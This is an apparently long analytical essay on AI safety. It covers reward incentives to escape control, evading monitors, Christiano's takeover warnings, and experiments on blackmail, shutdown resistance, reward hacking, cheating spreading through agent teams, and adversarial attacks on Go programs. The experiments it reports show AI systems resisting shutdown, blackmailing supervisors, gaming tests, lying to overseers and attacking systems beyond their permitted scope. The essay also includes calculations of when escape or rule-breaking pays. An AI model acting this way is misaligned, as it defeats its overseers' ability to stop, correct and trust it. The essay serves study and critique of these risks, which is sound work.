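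If such an agent runs an online shop, its reward might be money. People who can withhold the reward or switch the agent off put its future income at risk, so a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to deceive them and to remove their control if it gets the opportunity.

The longer an agent's planning horizon, the more it can gain by escaping human control. Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that its overseers shut it down for good. Over 10,000 days, it can expect about 100 units if it behaves well. If it escaped their control, it would collect all 10,000, so trying to escape raises its expected reward even if the attempt fails 98% of the time and failure ends its reward. Over ten days, it can expect about 9.6 units if it behaves well and would collect 10 if it escaped, so trying raises its expected reward only if the attempt succeeds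 more than about 96% of the time.

The argument assumes an agent that plans for reward. Reinforcement learning guarantees only that behaviour rewarded in training becomes more common. A network could learn a habit of answering customers promptly without having any concept of reward. How closely trained networks resemble the calculating agent in the example is an empirical question that the incentive argument cannot settle.

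If a developer builds such an agent, testing won't help much. To learn whether it would seize control, the developer has to give it a chance to. A real chance may itself lead to disaster, so the developer needs a fake one. But an agent that detects the fake will behave well to get released, and convincing fakes get harder to make as agents become more capable. OpenAI's tests caught a deceptive model in autumn 2026, so fakes still work on some current systems, though nobody can count the models that detected the fakes.

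Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban the building of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to make them, and impose a duty to report. Because the ban has to work without test results, regulators would have to judge a system by what goes into it. Cohen and Hutter ask for more lenient treatment of imitation learners, arguing that they are a different kind of system and that restricting them heavily too could stall the effort to restrict planners.

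### What reward training leaves of the imitator

That division would be easy to apply if companies sold pure imitators. They sell imitators that they have gone on to train with rewards. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, another paper that Russell co-wrote, describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents on a leash. The leash is a penalty for straying from the purely predictive base model. In its standard form, training maximises

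average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets how tight the leash is. The best solution gives each course of action a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose a model is trained to make a program pass its tests. The base model fixes the program honestly 999 times in 1,000 and rewrites the tests once, as a human programmer occasionally might, and rewriting the tests earns one more unit of reward. With β = 1, the trained model cheats about 0.3% of the time. With β = 0.1, it cheats 96% of the time, so reinforcement learning has made a rare behavior learned from humans common.

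Cohen and colleagues show that the natural response, holding the agent closer to the base model, is not reliable for an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. In a situation unlike anything in its data, such a predictor is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many different actions. An agent that gets itself into unfamiliar situations can then act strangely with little penalty. An imitator that is quite safe by itself thus may not be enough to keep another agent safe.

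Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same worry to safety rules. He starts from an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions that it appeared to understand. In his analysis, an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose success is worth 10, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, a gain of 5 on average. If the monitor catches one violation in five, a penalty of 20 reduces the reward by only 4 on average, so the agent still gains by breaking the rule. The developer can remove this incentive by raising the penalty above 25. But further training can also teach the agent to evade the monitor, and if the monitor catches only one violation in twenty, the penalty has to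 exceed 100.

Baum objects that such training favours treating a rule as an obstacle and not as evidence of what the people who wrote it want. The assistance game depends on machines inferring what people want from such evidence, so Baum is describing the machine Russell set out to avoid, built on top of the model trained by imitation that Russell objects to. Baum's analysis of incentives shows what training can favour, not how often real models learn to do this.

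Paul Christiano warned about the same kind of training in November 2026, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in control, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at about even if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the diagnosis Christiano shared with his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people. This diagnosis applies to RLHF as much as to training on test suites.

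His example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had given a challenge. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When it ran into the project's human maintainer, it lied to him, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and hacked his email. Sydney kept repeating itself to a man who wanted to leave, but this agent changed tactics each time it met resistance, which is much better evidence of something like the pursuit of a goal. The example doesn't show whether the behaviour came from imitation or reinforcement learning. Any model could have picked up the old human trick of inventing supporters from its training text, and rewards for success encourage persistence in the face of obstacles.

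A week later, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at about 10% and called on companies to stop improving their algorithms for both pretraining and reinforcement learning (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He called for the pause because he thinks the companies' security is too weak to prevent theft, so his proposal doesn't favour either side of the dispute over imitation.

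In 2026, alignment researchers argued on internet forums about whether starting from human text keeps a model's later goals human. The optimists think it probably does. Good scientists and entrepreneurs pursue ambitious aims for years without becoming ruthless, and a model might do the same if it starts from human writing and its developers keep training it to have a good character. People also notice when a subgoal has drifted from what they care about, and a model that had learned this habit could correct itself.

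The sceptics imagine sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find new sciences inside. To develop those sciences, the models would have to keep updating their parameters on their own ideas, and they would need a way to select which ideas to keep. The sceptics say that this selection must use some measure of what works, which amounts to an objective, and that the original human text would become a vanishingly small share of what the models had learned. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a similar forecast about one published plan for reinforcement learning agents, and compares the likely result to a human sociopath who cooperates only while it benefits him.

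Some of the sceptics doubt that language models could ever do such open-ended research. They point out that it is easy to copy a chess program at its current strength, but not the process by which it improves. Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced within about a month. These make the doubt harder to sustain, although proving theorems is not yet the same as founding new fields unaided. If the sceptics are right about dilution, a different problem would replace the one Russell fears, that machines will acquire human goals. Enough training on results would remove the vices a model had learned from people, but it would also remove the scruples.

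## What experiments show about goals in language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models in situations where their behavior would reveal a goal. For example, a model reads that a newer version is about to replace it, is ordered to stop work, or has to choose between two states of the world. Nearly all of these experiments can show a model acting out a goal in one context, but very few can detect a goal that it pursues across contexts. Few can distinguish between what a model learned from human text and what it learned through rewards.

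### Blackmail

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment. The philosopher David Thorstad describes its main scenario in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

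Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, and says models often went ahead despite direct orders not to do harm. Those figures are probably not typical of all 16. Gomez ran the same scenario on ten models and found a rate of 38.73%, which fell to 1.21% when the models were given an escalation channel that an outside party controlled. Much of the blackmail seems to have depended on the scenario offering no other way out, although self-preservation could explain part of the drop, since a complaint might also save the model.

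To blackmail the supervisor, Claude 4 had to connect two unrelated facts and see that one gave it power over the person responsible for the other. This is good evidence that a model can act out a goal competently. But the experiment cannot show whether the model would carry a wish to survive into a conversation on another subject. The model had also gone through every stage of training, so the blackmail alone doesn't show which stage produced it.

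Newer models mostly don't repeat this behaviour. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scene and a corporate espionage scene with the same prompt template and email tools. Every model refused to spy. In the blackmail scene, the models refused or hedged, and some answers reached the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test.

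A score of zero on a famous test may show only that models have learned its scenario, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public tests. Anthropic wrote new simulated deployments for a follow-up in summer 2026 and still found concerning behaviour in frontier models. Four Anthropic case studies describe models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels for AI monitoring and coaching whistleblowers. None of these behaviours obviously helps a model survive, so they are good evidence of misconduct but poor evidence of a survival instinct.

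### Orders to stop

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave 13 models a list of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, each model received a message warning that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

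These models had no instruction to put the shutdown ahead of the maths. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%, and its resistance dropped to 2% only when the prompt put the instruction above all others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that, oddly, most models in the same experiments resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

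Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. When they explained that the way to shut down was to keep calling the command, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and install a more capable system. If a survival instinct had caused the resistance, it should have been strongest in that version.

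Thorstad adds that the persistent resistance came largely from one model out of 13, in a single task where carrying on harmed nobody. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think the study supports fears of catastrophe. His points give more reason to doubt that the models have a survival instinct than to trust them to obey, since a model that ignores an unclear order to stop is a problem whatever its motive.

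Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a stop request into 150 recorded work sessions, 50 from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 from real developers' conversations with a coding assistant. Seven models faced six versions of the request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 trials, and could check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. The models failed to stop in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on the two benchmarks and in 1.4% of trials in the real sessions. The worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, reached 11.7% on one benchmark, while Anthropic's Fable 5 never went above 0.1%.

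Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same benchmark rose to 47.5% and Fable's rose from zero to 23%. Some of that may be sensible caution. When the researchers planted fake stop orders in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable obeyed one and Qwen none. A test that gives a model no way to check who is asking therefore can't distinguish resistance to a stop order from suspicion that the order is fake.

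Suspicion can't fully explain the failures to stop, because 60.8% of those in the real sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. About a quarter of the failures in those sessions came with the explanation that the task came first. On one benchmark, more than half of the failures came with no explanation. When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was nearly gone and ordered to terminate, it took this as a reason to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

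Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish motives. Still, these reasons fit Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it has a job to finish, better than the inherited survival instinct he described in New Delhi. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would also be likely to produce an urge to finish, since it rewards finished tasks. The experiment compares models but does not vary their training, so it cannot confirm that the urge comes from reinforcement learning.

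### Preferences that hold from one question to the next

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to a lasting goal. They wrote 500 short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two at a time and asked which the model would prefer. Then they fitted a value to each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

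P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. With a gap of 2, it should pick x 98% of the time.

A model that chose at random between each pair would not fit this formula, because it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse cycle, in a quarter of all triples. The largest models formed such cycles in fewer than 1% of triples. Larger models fit the formula better, and simple readouts of their internal states recovered the values almost as well as the choices did. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

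GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to futures in which their own preferences had changed, but they strongly opposed gaining power by physical force.

This is solid evidence that models represent a ranking of outcomes. Because the same ranking appears in separate queries, it also looks like the beginnings of a goal that a model pursues across contexts. But a model that was only a mixture of human writers, as in the formula for next-word prediction, could also give much the same average answer each time it faced the same neutral question. Choosing A over B when asked is also very different from working to bring A about.

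Zhou and Ackerman tested that last step in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first repeated the measurement on seven models and again got coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In one version of the prompt, winning would lead a sponsor to fund something the model ranked high, and in the other, something it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing what the sponsor would fund.

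Work done for the preferred prize won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. Prizes that nearly anyone would call harmful did lead to worse work, which won 40.5% of the time, but Zhou and Ackerman chose those prizes because developers had probably trained models to reject such causes. They also cite work in which models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals, so preferences can affect what a model recommends without making it try harder.

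Even the rankings are less stable than they look in a single study. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's choices shift with the order of the options, the persona and how the task is presented. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than its stated preferences do.

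Mazeika and colleagues guess that the rankings come from pretraining, because larger models' rankings resemble one another and developers train them on overlapping text. That is plausible, but developers also fine-tune their models in similar ways, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### Human text or rewards?

To find out where a behaviour comes from, researchers have to change the training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail: its training on behaviour had accidentally encouraged it, the habit had carried over from other training, or safety training had left a gap and Claude had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining. Anthropic concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company blaming "internet text that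 portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that its researchers pointed to science fiction in particular.

This supports Russell's view that a bad goal can come from pretraining. Russell blames the survival instinct of the people who wrote the text, while Anthropic's account is that Claude learned from stories how an AI behaves when somebody tries to shut it down. The remedies differ too, because developers can add or remove stories about robots but can't remove the will to live from human writing.

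In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. One was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that would be useful to an AI with its own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

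| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added text | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These models had not been through reinforcement learning, so the differences must come from the text they were trained on. The differences partly survived later training. Both the ordinary model and the one given extra examples of good behavior then received identical fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad answer 34% of the time, and the one with extra good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. The test was limited to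 small models picking one of two answers, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition.

That experiment did not include outcome-based reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* added it in March 2026, using a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI first trained two versions on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories, one on stories about well-behaved AIs and the other on stories about misbehaving ones. A third version was trained on neither. All three then trained on maths, coding and reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and none had safety training.

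The versions still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gap was smaller. It mostly vanished in more realistic conversations and in tests where the model acts as an agent. On a version of the blackmail scene, both story-trained versions behaved better than the one trained without stories, and the one with good examples did best. Reinforcement learning seems to weaken what a model learned from text, as sceptics about human-like AI predict, but it did not make the models ruthless in this experiment. Scores on the conversational tests improved as reinforcement learning went on, except on blackmail.

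*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small amount of contrary training data can largely override a motive learned from documents. The models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One model was first trained on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. After fine-tuning on examples where the charter's choice was also the most profitable ship, it followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two differed. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

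That model kept endorsing the charter in conversation. In a related test with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose the profitable ship. In those cases it represented the charter's goal without pursuing it, which is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from its statements.

Early text still affects what later training does. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, changed only the last stretch of pretraining. The models scored within about a point of one another after fine-tuning but ended up far apart after the same reinforcement learning. Such effects are hard to predict. Ye,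 Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that induce behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read samples predicted the effect 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares models' answers with people's in psychology experiments. Base models, which have had only pretraining, come closer to human behaviour with each generation. Later training moves them away again, and in the Qwen family the average gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap was widest in reasoning and language tasks. The experiments measure how people think and decide, not what they want, so they show that later training weakens imitation but not how it affects goals.

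Reinforcement learning can also make a bad behaviour common in a model that rarely showed it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks where cheating earned the reward. On separate problems that can only be passed by cheating, its cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The starting model was the same, so the rewards must account for the rise, although they may have strengthened a trick the model had learned from human text.

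### Copying a cheat from a teammate

Models can also pick up new behaviors during a task, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions told agents not to write code around the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

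When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, with each piece marked accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a cheat marked accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

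This looks like the updating that next-word training teaches, in which the agent treats an accepted cheat in the record as evidence about what kind of team this is and continues accordingly. Honest messages reduced cheating. When one teammate in an unmarked record had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated, but only 12 did after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings.

The agents were not simply copying, though. Among lone agents, who had no teammate to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record and no such sentence. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid concludes that the accepted mark acts partly as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works.

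One would expect outcome-based reinforcement learning to make models favour whatever the grader accepts. But Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small open models, also copied accepted cheats, and it dates from 2024, before that kind of training became a large part of how models are made. The study did not vary training, so it can't show how much of the tendency comes from reinforcement learning and how much from other sources.

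The habit mostly stayed within its context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they were still in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. So models act out this goal, and it can spread through a whole team before anyone clears the record. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved the same kind of faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

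### Are the models only playing a part?

Sceptics object that such experiments are contrived. They argue that few inboxes contain both a shutdown notice and proof of the sender's adultery, and that a model trained on many stories about machines fighting back will act out the same story. Anthropic accepts much of this in its own explanation of the behaviour. Researchers wrote the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 96% blackmail rate does not estimate how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

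In the study by Lynch and colleagues, models blackmailed more often when their private reasoning treated the scenario as real. This fits badly with the stronger version of the objection, that models misbehave because they know they are in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, measured rates of misbehavior may be too low.

The main reply is that a model that is only performing still has real effects if it has real tools. *The Law of Stop* observes that text in which a model resists shutdown does nothing until a program executes it. Whether that program controls anything real depends on how people have connected it, not on what the model believes it is doing. Khursheed and colleagues cite a Claude model that kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. This belief made the model more dangerous. Khursheed and colleagues also cite OpenAI agents that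 attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

The role-play objection therefore weakens the case that models have a lasting will to survive, but it doesn't show that they are safe to connect to important systems.

Russell's public account of these experiments blurs the difference. A January 2026 *Germansplaining* column in The New World reports on his talk in Munich. According to the column, when testers give an AI a reason to behave badly, "it invariably does", and systems will copy their code, blackmail managers, kill people and even launch nuclear strikes to avoid being switched off. "Invariably" is the columnist's paraphrase and may be stronger than anything Russell said. The claim was already wrong when the column appeared. GPT-5 had stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt clearly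 told it to comply, Gomez's ten models had blackmailed in fewer than 40% of trials, and the newest Claude models had scored zero on the blackmail test.

His argument about control does not depend on the exaggeration. If agents ignored genuine requests to stop at the 1.4% rate that Biyani and colleagues measured in developers' real sessions, they would keep working after 14,000 of every million requests.

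## Why opaque systems cannot support strong safety claims

Developers can measure how often a model ignores an order to stop, but nobody can yet explain how the network arrives at that behaviour or predict which orders it will ignore next. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that deep learning systems are black boxes, "not because we cannot examine their internals", but because people who examine them mostly can't understand what they find. An engineer with a copy of a language model can print out every parameter and record every number the model computes while producing a reply. Each step is simple arithmetic, but nobody can explain why billions of these steps produce a polite refusal in one conversation and a blackmail threat in another.

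In his telling, earlier AI was more like aeronautics. Researchers built systems from parts whose purpose they knew and could usually predict whether a design change would help. Deep learning relies instead on training, which makes quintillions of small adjustments to the parameters, and no person chooses any of them.

Running a model on an input shows only what it does with that input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts just 20 tokens long, so any claim that a model is safe is mostly a claim about inputs nobody has tried. Extending test results to those inputs requires a justification. Engineers who know the properties of a bridge's steel can use the theory of structures to calculate how the bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. Without a comparable theory of the model, testers can only assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones.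 A good test record is strong evidence when that assumption holds, but it won't hold if somebody has a reason to look for exceptions.

Russell gave the senators two examples of people finding exceptions. An attacker can make an image classifier put a photograph in any category by invisibly altering a few pixels. Cryptographers have shown that a company training a network for a client can plant a hidden trigger that the client can't detect. For some kinds of network, this is true even if the client has all the parameters. An accidental flaw should be easier to find than a deliberately hidden one, but the result shows that having the parameters isn't always enough to discover what a network will do.

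### The giant birds

Companies often say that they can't comply with a rule requiring high-confidence statements about safety. Russell answered this in a July 2024 talk with a made-up history of aviation. In it, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane soon lost out to the breeding of larger and larger birds. Once wingspans reached 150 or 200 feet, the birds could carry passengers, and most investors backed them. The breeders then asked the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, to certify a bird. It refused, because in every test the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and it told the breeders to come back with proof that accidents would be rare. The breeders lobbied Congress to get rid of the rules.

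Russell argues that the breeders created their own difficulty. The companies chose a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and he doesn't see why the public should drop its requirement because of that choice. He told the story again in January 2026, in an online session of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads. In the notes and quotations in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he suggests that "training a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may be the wrong way to build something that has to come with guarantees.

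The story is a good answer to the companies' complaint, but it makes the regulator's job look easier than it is. An inspector can fail a bird that eats people on test flights without knowing any bird physiology. It is harder to judge a bird that has carried passengers for years without an accident, but whose breeders still can't explain why it behaves well. Russell's group found something close to that case in the board game Go.

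### A superhuman program with a blind spot

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest program anyone can download. Russell puts such programs more than 1,000 rating points above the best human. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

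In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which Russell co-wrote, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network for what it would do in any position but had no access to its parameters. It started by playing at random against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win. The researchers trained it only on the attacker's own moves because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

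The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Training the new attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

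The ring attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker still won 97.3% of games. When KataGo examined ten million per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

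A person can learn the trick too. The player in the study was Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, so Russell overstated the result when he told the senators that an "average" player could beat these programs. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

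KataGo is still ahead of everyone in ordinary play. In July 2026, according to the South Korean news agency Yonhap, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start in the deciding game and about five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a good result for him. Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in ordinary play, while Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine and still beat it with the ring. The versions and time limits differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

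### Why years of good play hid the flaw

By the time Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, enthusiasts and professionals had been practising against KataGo and analysing games with it for about three years. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

This is because players who are trying to play well don't produce these positions. The attacker's moves lose to any competent amateur, so no serious player would try them. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, so it practised on the positions that its own play produced. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious game in a million drifts into a ring position and that KataGo loses nearly all of those games. It would then lose about one game in a million to the flaw, which nobody would notice among its ordinary losses. But an opponent who knows how to steer towards the ring can beat the same network almost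 every time, because that opponent is choosing the inputs.

KataGo's own estimates gave no warning either. For most of a losing game, it put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. An opaque system's own confidence estimates therefore don't solve the problem.

Search didn't prevent KataGo's defeat, even though it is the part of the program that people understand completely. It looks ahead using the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches, and those evaluations were wrong. This complicates Russell's hope of assembling AI from well-understood components, since a single opaque component can make the whole system unreliable.

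### What the repairs achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a later version that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program when that program searched about 4,000 continuations per move. The attacker still won by capturing a ring.

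Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would hold. By the end of 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much training against rings. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same work for general readers, a new ring attacker still won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations per move, and 27% when it searched 16 times as far. Another attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched less deeply, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, with a bigger ring, that beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply.

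They also trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but at the deepest search they tested, it lost 42% of games to the last one, which took only about a quarter as much computing power to train. To test whether the type of network was to blame, they built a professional-level Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It lost 78% of games to a ring attacker.

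The repairs did make attacks take more computing power, and some attackers that beat a repaired KataGo when it searched shallowly almost always lost when it searched more deeply. Defending against a known attack takes little computation, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But in their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. To a human player, the various rings look much the same and are equally easy to deal with. KataGo had learned to answer the rings it had practised against but had never learned the general idea of a ring.

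Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually fragile. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against itself may have left KataGo with its blind spot. Language models learn instead from an enormous variety of human text, so I would not expect them to share that particular weakness. But Go is also simpler than a chatbot's setting in ways that should help the program, since an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and everybody agrees on what counts as losing. The lesson for language models is that a system can be far better than any human on average, even after years of use, and still fail nearly every time against someone who knows its weaknesses.

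### Reading the neurons

The argument from opacity holds only as long as people don't understand how the networks work, and interpretability researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a network do. In 2023, Russell compared their work to neuroscience with better instruments and said that the remaining ignorance persisted despite researchers' efforts.

At that time, single neurons looked like a poor place to start. A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that combines its inputs into one number, and many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to describe the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. These features are easier to name than single neurons.

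Single neurons now look more useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features. They used this to trace circuits, groups of neurons that together cause a particular output.

This counts against Russell's statement that the insides of such systems are "largely impossible to understand", but it doesn't yet let anyone predict what a model will do in a new situation. If, for illustration, nine neurons in ten had one clear job and a behaviour depended on 20 neurons picked at random, the chance that all 20 were clear would be only about 12%. Neurons in real circuits aren't picked at random, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but a high share of clear neurons doesn't guarantee many clear circuits.

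A more basic difficulty is that researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the text that activates it and choosing a description that fits. The label is a generalisation from the inputs they have tried, which is the same kind of evidence as KataGo's three years of good games. A neuron that responds to legal language in every document anyone has checked might do something else when an attacker constructs a strange prompt. Autoencoder features also need care, because some of the usual quality scores are good even for untrained networks with random parameters.

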